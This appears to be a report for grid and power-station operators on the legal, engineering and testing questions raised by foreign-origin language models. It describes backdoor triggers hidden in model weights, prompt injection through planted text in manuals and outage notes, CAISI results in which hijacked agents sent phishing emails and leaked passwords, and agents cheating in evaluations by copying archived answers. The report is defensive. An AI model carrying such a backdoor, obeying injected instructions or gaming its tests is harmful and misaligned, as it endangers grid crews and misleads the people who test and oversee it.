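The first part concerns the source. The transaction must involve equipment, or a critical component, software, firmware, digital service, maintenance service or remote-access capability associated with it, that was designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by people under a Covered Foreign Entity's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. The second part concerns risk. The transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access, supply disruption or similar harm to the bulk-power system,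 an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

Section 5 defines a Covered Foreign Entity by reference to countries under American arms embargoes or sanctions, and to the people and companies subject to their governments. China is on the arms-embargo list, so Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba appear to qualify without further decision. The Secretary can add others, but unless he does, a French or Canadian developer would not qualify.

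The order never mentions AI models. Section 5(b) defines the equipment as items used in substations, control rooms or generating stations and lists them, from transformers and inverters to industrial control systems and safety instrumented systems. The EMS is not on the list by name, although it could count as an industrial control system. Officials may consider associated software and update mechanisms when they decide whether equipment is covered. The definition excludes items that are not on the list, or that have broader uses unrelated to the order's security concerns.

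Judging by its wording, the order therefore probably doesn't cover a general-purpose language model on its own, including the document assistant in Example A. The same weights could be covered if a supplier built them into a plant control system, because they would then be software associated with listed equipment. An official could also argue that the order should cover a model in a control room despite its other uses, because it raises the same concerns about hidden access that the order describes.

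American-assembled equipment that contains foreign weights is a harder case. Section 5(c) defines "foreign-produced" as "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". On an ordinary reading, equipment assembled in Ohio is not foreign-produced, whatever software it contains. Section 2(a) would not apply to it, even if the weights came from a covered developer. This is odd because the first part of the test expressly covers foreign software, but the test applies only if the equipment itself is foreign-produced.

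The table applies this reading to five cases. Every entry in the last column is an inference, and the Energy Department's rules could change any of the answers.

| Case | Foreign-produced equipment? | Covered developer? | Likely position under section 2(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made control system with a Chinese model | Yes | Yes | Prohibited if the Secretary finds one of the listed risks |
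| German-made control system with a Chinese model | Yes | Yes, for the model | Could be prohibited because of the model |
| American-assembled control system with a Chinese model | Probably not | Yes, for the model | Probably outside |
| German-made control system with an American model | Yes | No | Outside, unless another part comes from a covered source |
| Chinese model in an office document assistant | No, not listed equipment | Yes | Probably outside |

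If this reading is right, the order could stop a utility from buying a German control system that contains a Chinese model but let it buy an American system that contains the same model. Relying on this difference would be risky for a supplier, because the rules may define "foreign-produced" more broadly, and section 2(f), which prohibits transactions designed to evade the order, might apply to a company that moved final assembly to America for that purpose.

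Section 2(b) covers equipment that a company acquired or installed before the order. After making the same determinations, the Secretary may set conditions on its use, maintenance and updating, and may order the owner to isolate, disconnect, replace or remove it. Before ordering any of those four steps, he must consider reliability, safety, the availability of secure replacements and continuity of service. He may also phase in compliance. Because the section covers "foreign manufactured or operated" equipment, it might apply to an American-made system that a foreign company runs remotely, but the order does not define "operated".

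National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) calls it unresolved whether IEEPA lets the government order a utility to remove equipment the utility owns outright and in which no foreign party still has an interest. The government may have a stronger argument for model weights than for an electrical transformer. The developer of an open-weight model normally keeps the copyright and only licenses the weights, so it arguably still has an interest in every copy. But IEEPA does not let the President restrict imports of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. It is an open question whether model weights fall under the exception.

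The order also lets the Secretary approve an otherwise prohibited transaction on condition that the buyer takes protective measures, and publish a list of pre-qualified equipment and vendors. An operator that can already show where a model came from, what it can reach and who can update it would be better placed to apply for approval.

### Waiting for the Energy Department's rules

Most of these questions depend on rules that the order requires the Secretary to publish within 120 days, by 24 December 2026. The Energy Department began by requesting information on 9 September, with comments due a month later, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026). The department asked how to define the equipment, software and digital services that the order covers, how to trace supply chains, and what to do about equipment already in use. It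 invited replies from utilities, software developers and cloud providers.

*Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that manufacturers want clearer rules, particularly for software, because its country of origin can be hard to determine. The request for information also reopened the definition of "foreign-produced", so the department may not accept the ordinary reading of section 5(c). Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026) ranks the definition among the request's most consequential questions.

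News coverage up to 4 December reported no implementing rule, and the deadline was almost three weeks away. The order requires rules only "as needed", so the department could meet the deadline with something brief and leave the hard cases for later.

President Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, but it produced very little. The Energy Department used it mainly to prohibit certain Chinese equipment serving critical defence facilities, in December of that year. The Biden administration revoked the prohibition four months later and eventually let the emergency lapse. An operator planning a purchase this winter can't assume the same will happen again, because the Secretary may decide on a transaction after the company has signed the contract. A clause that lets the buyer cancel the purchase or replace the model if the Secretary prohibits it would cost much less than a dispute.

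### What Washington has done about Chinese models

In July 2026, CNBC reported that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI. According to Engadget's account of that report (Cooper, 2026, *CNBC*), officials were unhappy that American companies were turning to Chinese models to cut costs. No general restriction had followed by late November.

The administration was divided over what to do. Less than two weeks after the CNBC report, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the discussions who described a campaign to publicise possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models instead of banning them. In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It could not establish whether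 the idea was gaining support, and wrote that officials had so far "stopped short of restricting" Chinese AI companies.

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Private utilities are not federal agencies, but the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, is part of the Energy Department, so the ban probably applies to it. The ban names only DeepSeek, although Reuters had reported a month earlier that a government website was using a model from Alibaba to search proposed regulations.

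The No Adversarial AI Act would go further. Its sponsors, who include Moolenaar and come from both parties, introduced it in June 2025. A federal council would list AI made by companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exemption, such as one for research. The bill does not appear to have become law. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong, since Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, were still asking in November 2026 for a ban on Chinese models in government systems. Even if passed, the bill would not directly bind a private utility.

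Their November report is more relevant to power companies. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of its 12 recommendations, including removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. These recommendations are proposals from two committee chairmen and create no legal duties. They do suggest which uses Congress would restrict first, and a control-room agent is a more likely target than a document search tool.

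### American rules already in force

American grid operators must already follow CIP-013, a supply-chain standard that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation wrote and federal regulators enforce. An operator must have a plan for assessing suppliers' security when it buys computer systems for its more important control centres, substations and power stations. The plan must cover how suppliers report incidents and vulnerabilities, how the operator controls their remote access, and how it verifies that software and updates are authentic and unaltered.

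CIP-013 names no countries and does not require operators to find out who trained a model. An operator could check a valid signature on an American product, satisfy that part of the standard, and never learn that the weights were Chinese. The standard applies to systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. The document assistant in Example A would normally fall outside it, and a nuclear station follows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity rules for most of its systems anyway. An American version of the agent in Example B is a borderline case, because it cannot act, but a dispatcher might issue a bad order from it within 15 minutes. Treating it as covered would be safer.

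Texas's Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act of 2021 prohibits businesses from making contracts concerning critical infrastructure, including the electric grid, that would give certain foreign-linked companies direct or remote access to the infrastructure or control over it. The ban covers companies headquartered in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and companies owned or controlled by those countries' governments or citizens. The law exempts access that the customer allows for warranty and support. A 2023 amendment requires companies in the state's main electricity market to report purchases of critical grid equipment and services from such suppliers and to attest that the purchases will not give those suppliers access or control.

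This law seems to treat hosted and downloaded models very differently, though this too is an inference. A Chinese company that hosted an agent with access to a Texan EMS would have the remote access that the law forbids. If the utility instead runs the company's model weights on its own isolated server, the company has no access and may have no contract with the utility beyond a standard licence. The law would therefore prevent some data leaks and remote interference, but it would not address a backdoor in downloaded weights.

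### European rules

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems more by their use than by their origin. It classifies any AI system intended as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. The EU has postponed the start of these duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

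The agent in Example B might not qualify as a safety component. A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The agent's redispatch and switching orders affect safety, which favours including it, but the supplier could argue that the agent only drafts them for a human dispatcher. The transmission company should settle the question in the contract rather than wait for 2027.

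The same law also helps with the origin record. Since August 2025, developers placing new general-purpose models on the European market, including open-weight ones, have had to publish a summary of their training content. The summaries are too broad to reveal a single poisoned document, but they give the operator something to enter under training data. Fine-tuning complicates the question of who the developer is. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a developer itself if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. By Anysphere's own figures, it used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, so in Europe it would probably count as the developer of Composer 2. An operator that asked only for the legal developer's name could therefore truthfully be given an American company's name for a model with a Chinese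 base.

The EU's NIS2 directive also requires energy companies to manage risks from their direct suppliers, and a separate code for cross-border electricity sets supply-chain controls for the most important grid companies. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to keep a component list. None of these laws excludes American or Chinese models. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a stricter system under which the EU could designate countries of cybersecurity concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in critical sectors.

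Lithuania has already introduced a ban on its own. Since May 2025, companies from countries it considers a national security threat, including China, may not remotely access the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. Owners of existing plants had another year to comply. A Lithuanian solar farm may keep its Chinese inverters, but the manufacturer may not control them from abroad. The same principle applied to language models would forbid a Chinese-hosted agent in a wind farm's control system but permit downloaded Chinese weights on a local server, much as the Texas law seems to.

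### Export rules in the developer's country

The developer's own government may also restrict a model. On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list and immediately began requiring companies to register certain exports of them, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft thresholds for models include 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The draft also covers agents designed for critical information infrastructure, which could well include power grids.

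China's commerce ministry said the draft restrictions would not cover access to certain AI services over a network. If the final rules keep that exemption, an American power station that downloaded a Chinese model could have more trouble getting the next version than a company that uses the same model over a network. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until the final rules appear, the station should note in the update entry of its origin record that future versions may need a Chinese export licence.

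## Deciding which tasks the model may perform

Once an operator knows it may legally use a model, it has to decide which tasks to use it for. It has to decide this before testing, since nobody can design a fair test without knowing the tasks.

### A ladder of six tasks

The table ranks tasks by how directly the model's output reaches equipment. The middle column gives the worst outcome an engineer should plan for if a wrong output gets through. An action check is a conventional program that calculates the effect of a proposed command and blocks the command if it would break set limits.

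| Task | Worst credible consequence | What stands between output and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching documents offline | A fitter uses a wrong figure, damages a pump and is hurt | The original page, the fitter, inspection of the work |
| Summarising live data | The summary omits the alarm that matters, and the dispatcher acts too late | The original alarms and displays, the dispatcher |
| Advising an operator | The dispatcher makes a harmful decision she would not otherwise have made | Her own judgment and studies, then the order she writes herself |
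| Drafting a command | An error deep in a switching order puts voltage on a line where a crew is working | Her review, any action check, the crew's own precautions |
| Sending a command after approval | The same, or a command goes out that nobody approved | An approval step in software, any action check, site interlocks |
| Acting alone | Many wrong commands at many sites before anyone notices, and a regional blackout | Any action check, site interlocks, protection relays |

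The document assistant in Example A is on the lowest step. The agent in Example B drafts commands.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for the UK's nuclear regulator, uses four levels instead: information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. Its advice level ranges from suggestions to commands that a person must actively accept. The ladder here splits that level according to whether the agent's computer has a path to a breaker. When the agent only drafts orders, there is no path, and the dispatcher issues the order herself through the EMS. When the agent sends commands after approval, the path exists and only software blocks unapproved commands, so an intruder who gets past that software has an agent that can act without approval.

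Approval also has to apply to an exact command. If the agent rewrites the command after the dispatcher approves a draft, she has not approved the new version. The sending program should transmit the approved text unchanged, and should not send it if the grid has changed too much since she read it.

The lower steps can still do harm. Suppose 1,000 alarms arrive in an hour and the model reduces them to 20 lines. The dispatcher can check each line against the EMS, but the summary gives her no reason to look for an alarm it leaves out. Adelard warns that omissions and bias can be much harder to spot than false statements. It also asks whether staff will have the time and experience to notice errors, since a company may be buying the model to get through more work or to employ less skilled people.

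A model's tasks tend to move up the ladder without anyone deciding that they should. If the summaries in Example A are right for six months, some fitters will stop opening the page, and the assistant will then be giving advice. An operator should write down the permitted task, periodically check how staff actually use the model, and treat any move to a higher step as a new decision.

### What nine security agencies advise

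The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025, jointly with the FBI, the NSA and one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it. They should consider whether AI suits the job or whether an established tool would do. They should set up governance and testing, with named people responsible. They should also build in oversight and ways to fail safely, so that a process can return to ordinary automation or manual control. The NSA (2025) summarised part of the guidance as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

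In a fictional example in the guidance, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and it writes down its targets, such as 25 percent less downtime, before choosing a product. The only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A real operator should also list the opposite risk, that the model misses a failure when staff have stopped looking for one.

CISA distinguishes language models from other machine learning, which is software that learns from data. Predictive models, which might estimate when a bearing will wear out, typically work at Levels 0 to 3 of the Purdue model. Language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, on the business side, possibly using data exported from the control network. Here CISA describes common practice and does not prohibit anything. Example A fits this practice, while the agent in Example B is unusual because it works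 at Level 3. CISA also notes that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers.

The agencies are firmer about safety decisions. Because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods, they write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They define safety as physical safety, so this covers a decision to put voltage on a line where people may be working. It does not rule out advice. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies accept AI recommendations to operators at Level 3 and tell companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

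That wording allows the agent in Example B to draft a switching order, provided the dispatcher really makes the decision. If she has 40 drafts to approve in an hour, the agent is in practice making some of the decisions. The guidance is also voluntary, and it contains little about foreign models beyond a warning that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against a customer's interests.

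### The reliability bands of IEC 61508

Engineers can already use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, to decide how far to trust a device with a safety decision. A safety function does one protective job, such as shutting off steam when a turbine spins too fast. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets a limit on how likely the function is to fail.

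| Level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Dangerous failures per hour must be below |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 (1 in 10) | 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) | 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.00000001 |

The middle column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, and the last column to those needed more often or constantly. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of safety electronics, puts the SIL 1 limit more simply as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands.

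The required level depends on how often the danger arises and how often the company will accept an accident. Suppose a turbine starts to overspeed once in five years, and the company will accept a destroyed turbine at most once in 10,000 years. The shut-off may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed (0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005), which requires SIL 3.

Engineers can work towards that figure for a steam valve. If valves of this type stick unnoticed once in 200 years on average, and staff test the valve every year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average. The probability that the valve is stuck when needed is roughly 0.5 / 200, or 0.0025, which is too high. With monthly tests it falls to about 0.0002, which leaves some allowance for failures in the sensor and the logic.

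ABB's *SIL Methodology* explains that a system's safety integrity level depends on its architecture and "systematic capability" as well as its probability of failure. Systematic capability is the confidence that the designers have avoided mistakes that would make every copy fail in the same circumstances. This matters especially for software, which doesn't wear out and fails mainly because of design mistakes.

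### Why a language model has no such figure

An engineer must define failure before calculating how often it happens. This is easy for the steam valve but harder for the agent in Example B, because several redispatch orders may be acceptable and two experienced dispatchers may disagree about whether others are. Adelard points out that if people could specify the right answer to every input, they could probably write an ordinary program and would not need AI.

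For failures that are clear enough to count, such as putting voltage on a line where a crew is working, the main obstacle is getting a fair sample of tests. If a system passes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. A language model could answer 3,000 questions overnight. But the calculation holds only if the tests represent the situations the model will meet. Nobody has records of 3,000 real grid emergencies, and simulated ones include only what their designers thought of. Even three million tests would not reveal a backdoor if none contained its trigger.

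Testers also cannot safely infer how a model will behave in cases that fall between the ones they tested. If a relay trips correctly at 900 and 1,100 amperes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will at 1,000. But a language model might answer correctly when a document calls a line "North 2" and wrongly when it calls the same line the "second northern circuit". Changing the model changes its behaviour unpredictably, so each new version needs its own test evidence.

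Even full records of how the developer trained the model would help less than development records do for conventional software. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the part of a program that carries it out, but not to particular weights in a model. Some models give a confidence score with each answer, but Adelard advises against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

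Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, whether measured per demand or per year, except perhaps in the simplest applications. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK nuclear regulator ONR, repeats the main finding that researchers have not found a suitable way to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences. It adds that AI can work alongside other technology in many nuclear applications, and that the regulator now sees signs that good system design may make some of them demonstrably safe. The report is not a formal regulatory position. The project behind it studied image analysis, such as finding defects in radiographs, whose results a person can check more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model.

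International standards are still being developed. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI and functional safety, says it is difficult to guarantee the performance of functions built with machine learning. A fuller specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. Comments on a draft of its third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024) sets out joint principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, but states that they are neither requirements nor guidance.

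Like language models, dispatchers have no certified failure rate, yet they make safety decisions every day. Engineers allow for this by relying little on them, and commonly assume that an operator with time to respond to a clear alarm will fail one time in ten. This figure draws on decades of experience with people in control rooms, and dispatchers at different companies rarely make the same mistake at the same time. There is no comparable experience with language models yet, and it has not been shown that models sharing the same weights would rarely make the same mistake at once.

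### Multiplying the layers

A system can be safe even if one part is unreliable, as long as other parts catch its errors. Engineers estimate how often accidents will happen by multiplying how often a dangerous event starts by the chance that each protective layer fails.

The agent in Example B could draft a switching order that would put voltage on a line where a crew is working. All the figures here are invented. At the error rate assumed earlier, the agent makes 7.3 wrong proposals a year. If one in ten of those would endanger a crew, that is 0.73 a year. If anyone treated the agent as a safety function in frequent use, its rate would be about 0.00008 dangerous failures per hour, eight times the limit for SIL 1.

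| Layer | Chance that it fails | Dangerous orders still getting through per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.73 |
| The dispatcher reviews the draft | 1 in 10 | 0.073 |
| An action check compares it with the outage schedule | 1 in 10 | 0.0073 |
| The crew has connected the line to earth | 1 in 100 | 0.000073 |

The last line of the table equals one accident in about 13,700 years. The figure for the action check is deliberately cautious. IEC 61511, the process-plant version of the standard, allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a control system not built as a safety system. The earth connections are heavy cables that a crew clamps to the line after testing that it is dead. If someone then switches the line on, the current flows to earth and protection relays disconnect the line within a fraction of a second.

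The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and these are not fully independent. The agent, the dispatcher and the action check all rely on the same outage schedule. Suppose one dangerous proposal in fifty arises because somebody left the crew off the schedule. The line looks free to the agent, the dispatcher sees nothing wrong, and the action check passes the order, leaving only the earth connections to protect the crew. Those cases alone contribute 0.73 / 50 / 100, or 0.000146 accidents a year, which is twice the original total. Adding the other cases brings the risk to about one accident in 4,600 years, three times the original risk.

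A phone call to the crew's supervisor would help because he knows where his people are, but a second language model reading the same schedule would not.

Safety engineers routinely allow for hardware failures with a shared cause, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) covers how these failures affect the results. One common method uses a beta factor, the share of failures that affect all copies at once. If two valves each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. A beta factor of 5 percent adds shared failures at a rate of 1 in 2,000, five times the independent rate. Nobody has a well-founded beta factor for a dispatcher and a language model that use the same data.

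A deliberate attacker is a more serious problem because he can choose his moment instead of waiting for 0.73 chances a year. If he can also delete the crew from the schedule, he gets past both the dispatcher and the action check. The dispatcher's 1-in-10 figure is based on ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can design a draft to look right.

The earth connections still protect crews, because nobody can remove a clamp over a network. But an attacker who could try this on 100 crews, each with a 1 percent chance of faulty earthing, would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one unprotected crew. In practice, the first attempt would cause a visible fault and probably an investigation.

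To assess the risk of sabotage, an operator should list the layers that an attacker would have to defeat and ask how many he could reach from the same place, rather than multiply probabilities. A layer counts separately only if it does not share the model, its data or its network connection. This test matters most for a model from a hostile state. Multiplying probabilities is still useful for accidental errors.

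### Code, settings and advice that others apply

A model with no connection to a control network can still change what happens there. An engineer may ask a model running at Level 4 to write a program for a field controller at Level 1. The engineer may then check the program briefly and load it from a laptop.

A mistake of this kind in a relay setting can stay hidden for months. In the earlier example, redispatch keeps 500 megawatts on each of the city's two lines, so that either could carry the full 1,000 if the other failed. Suppose a model helps to calculate new relay settings, and an engineer accepts a value that makes the relay on one line trip at 900 megawatts. The error has no effect until the other line fails, perhaps months later. That line's power then moves to the remaining line, the wrongly set relay disconnects it, and the city loses both lines.

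The N-1 study might not have revealed the error. A power-flow program may use the line's rated limit of 1,000 megawatts without modelling the relay. A technician can inject a test current into the relay and confirm that it trips at the value on the settings sheet, but that only shows that the relay matches the sheet. Somebody has to recalculate the setting from the original line data, preferably with a conventional program and without seeing the model's answer.

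Relays have tripped healthy lines under heavy load. In the August 2003 blackout, a relay tripped an important line in Ohio because it registered high current and low voltage as a distant fault. The relay worked as its engineers had set it.

Maintenance advice can defeat redundancy in a similar way. Suppose the station in Example A has two cooling pumps so that one can take over from the other. If the assistant gives the wrong bolt torque and fitters use it on both, the pumps may fail within days of each other. Servicing the pumps several weeks apart would help, as long as the first pump shows its fault in that time. Using different crews would not help if both ask the same assistant.

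An operator may also receive such work without knowing it. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. An American manufacturer could use a Chinese model to write the program in a field controller and then ship a product that contains no Chinese weights. A component list would probably not show this, so the buyer has to ask how the supplier wrote the code and who reviewed it. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, says that the planned ISO/IEC specification will cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions as well as AI inside them.

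A task's place on the ladder should depend on where its output ends up. Writing a relay setting belongs on the same rung as drafting a command, even if the model runs in an office with no network connection. In one respect it deserves more caution, because a bad setting can go unnoticed until the next emergency, while a dispatcher sees the effect of a bad command fairly soon.

### Tasks that need no extra safeguard

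Many office tasks need only the precautions that any business would take. A power company could use a foreign-origin model to translate a published regulation, edit a job advertisement or summarise public reports about electricity prices. The model's country of origin makes little difference to the grid in these cases, because nobody will apply the output to equipment, the model receives no information that would help an attacker, and staff can manage without it if the service stops.

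Whether a task needs safeguards can depend on its inputs. Summarising a public annual report is harmless, but using a model on a foreign supplier's server to summarise a confidential list of vulnerable substations is not. Meeting minutes may or may not be sensitive. Offline search of plant documents, as in Example A, needs a few precautions, mainly a link to the original page and a rule that fitters take critical figures from that page.

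An automatic action limited by a conventional device may be harmless at one site but not when many sites take it at once. Adelard accepts that a company may be able to tolerate AI failures if every output within the limits is safe. It adds that a random number generator would then be equally safe, so the company still has to show that the AI is worth having. If a model can change a battery's output by no more than 5 megawatts, the effect at one site is probably too small to matter. But if 600 batteries with the same product all changed output by that much in the same direction at once, the total would equal the 3,000-megawatt loss in the earlier example of sixty plants.

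## Testing the model before it is admitted

Before paying for its billing chatbot, the electricity retailer would collect a few hundred real questions, compare the model's answers with its staff's, measure speed and cost, and try to make the chatbot reveal another customer's details. A power station or grid operator should run the same ordinary acceptance test and then add to it.

| Addition | Document assistant (Example A) | Control-room agent (Example B) |
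|---|---|---|
| Plant-specific tasks | Questions from old work orders, including some that the manuals cannot answer | Past evenings from the archive, with the orders that dispatchers issued |
| Hostile inputs | Manuals in which testers have hidden instructions | Outage notes and forecasts in which testers have hidden instructions |
| Rare operating states | Emergency repairs and work under temporary procedures | High voltage, missing measurements, a grid split in two |
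| A full repeat after each change of weights | All of the above | All of the above |

### Questions the supplier has not seen

The operator should write its own test questions and keep them private, because a developer can choose which scores to publish and a model may have been trained on public questions. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old, on CAISI's own benchmarks, some of them unpublished. On benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen and reported itself, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results. An operator can do the same by writing down its questions and pass marks before the supplier's demonstration.

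The operator also has to test the product exactly as it will run, with the same weights, prompt, documents and tools. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight Chinese model, reports that scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt the developer recommends. CAISI ran a quantised copy of the model because Z.ai seems to serve that version. A power station that tests the full model and then installs a quantised one has not tested the weights it will run.

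Some of the questions for Example A should have no answer in the manuals, because a made-up bolt torque is worse than no answer. Testers should also ask each question several times and in different words.

For Example B, testers can replay an evening from the archive and compare the agent's draft with the dispatcher's order. They must first make sure the agent cannot find that order in the archive and copy it. CAISI has caught agents cheating in its own evaluations and advises testers to read the transcripts and close such loopholes.

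The archive contains few emergencies, so engineers have to simulate them. The most useful simulations are those in which a familiar remedy does harm. In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, operators damped grid oscillations by a method that also raised the voltage. A tester could recreate that situation and see whether the agent detects the higher voltage or reports only that the oscillations have stopped.

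The operator has to repeat the whole test whenever fine-tuning, quantising or replacement changes the weights, even if the supplier calls the change minor, and should install the update only if the model passes. This is practical only if a computer can run and mark most of the test, because a company that needs six weeks of engineers' time for each repeat will be tempted to skip one.

### What 30,000 clean trials can prove

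The earlier figure of about 3,000 clean tests for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes from a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance equal to 5 percent:

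(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the tester needs n = 3 / 0.0001, or 30,000 trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If the supplier instead corrects the fault, the tester has to start again with new questions, because the supplier may have fixed only the case that failed.

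One machine can run 30,000 trials in about ten days if each takes 30 seconds. But an engineer who spent five minutes marking each answer would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. A conventional program therefore has to do most of the marking, and it can only recognise clear failures, such as an order that overloads a line or switches on a line where a crew is working.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the testers take 300 evenings from the archive and describe each one in 100 ways, giving them 30,000 questions. If the agent's mistakes depend on the state of the grid rather than on the wording, they have only 300 useful trials and can bound the failure rate only at 1 in 100. The bound is even weaker for rare states. A perfect score in 40 simulated emergencies is compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

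Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would still allow the seven or so wrong proposals a year calculated earlier for Example B.

The rule of three also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so it does not limit the risk from a trigger that the testers did not include. Suppose a backdoor acts when two particular words appear side by side. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. If each of the 30,000 tests contains 1,000 words, they cover at most 30 million pairs, or 1.2 percent of the total. In practice they cover far fewer, because ordinary text repeats the same pairs. With a trigger of three words, the tests cover at most one possibility in four million. An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor acts will also pick a phrase that nobody types by accident.

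If the tests never include the trigger, a sabotaged model can give the same answers as a clean one. A perfect score is then equally likely from either model, so it gives the operator no evidence that the model is clean, and more tests of the same kind do not help.

Testers can still try triggers that would suit an attack on a grid. They can set the computer's clock to future dates, simulate very low grid frequency, and use the names of the company and its main substations. These tests take little effort and are worth doing, but they cover only the triggers that somebody thought of.

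### Weak security, political bias and intent

Critics of Chinese models often combine three different complaints. A model has weak security if an outsider can easily turn it against its user. It has a political bias if its developer's training or its government's rules shape what it says about certain subjects. The third complaint is that somebody deliberately gave the model a harmful behaviour. An operator may respond to weak security with better defences, but evidence of harmful intent would normally rule the model out.

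CAISI's first large evaluation, published in September 2025, mostly covered security and capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results do not depend on filters in DeepSeek's online service.

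In the security tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. This kind of attack is called prompt injection, or agent hijacking in CAISI's terms. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of asking that gets round a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

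The hijacking result matters more to a power company than the jailbreak result. A fitter using the document assistant has no reason to jailbreak it, but an outsider may be able to put text in a manual that the assistant reads. The ratio of 12 is hard to use without the underlying rates, since it could mean 1.2 percent against 0.1 or 60 percent against 5. The ratio also comes from office tasks such as handling email, and nobody has shown that it holds for outage schedules.

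CAISI is not neutral. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's results have been mixed. In July 2026, it tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with the most effective of 31 public attacks, chosen separately for each malicious task and each way of delivering the instructions. None succeeded. CAISI then used a program that keeps generating new attacks against the model being tested. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

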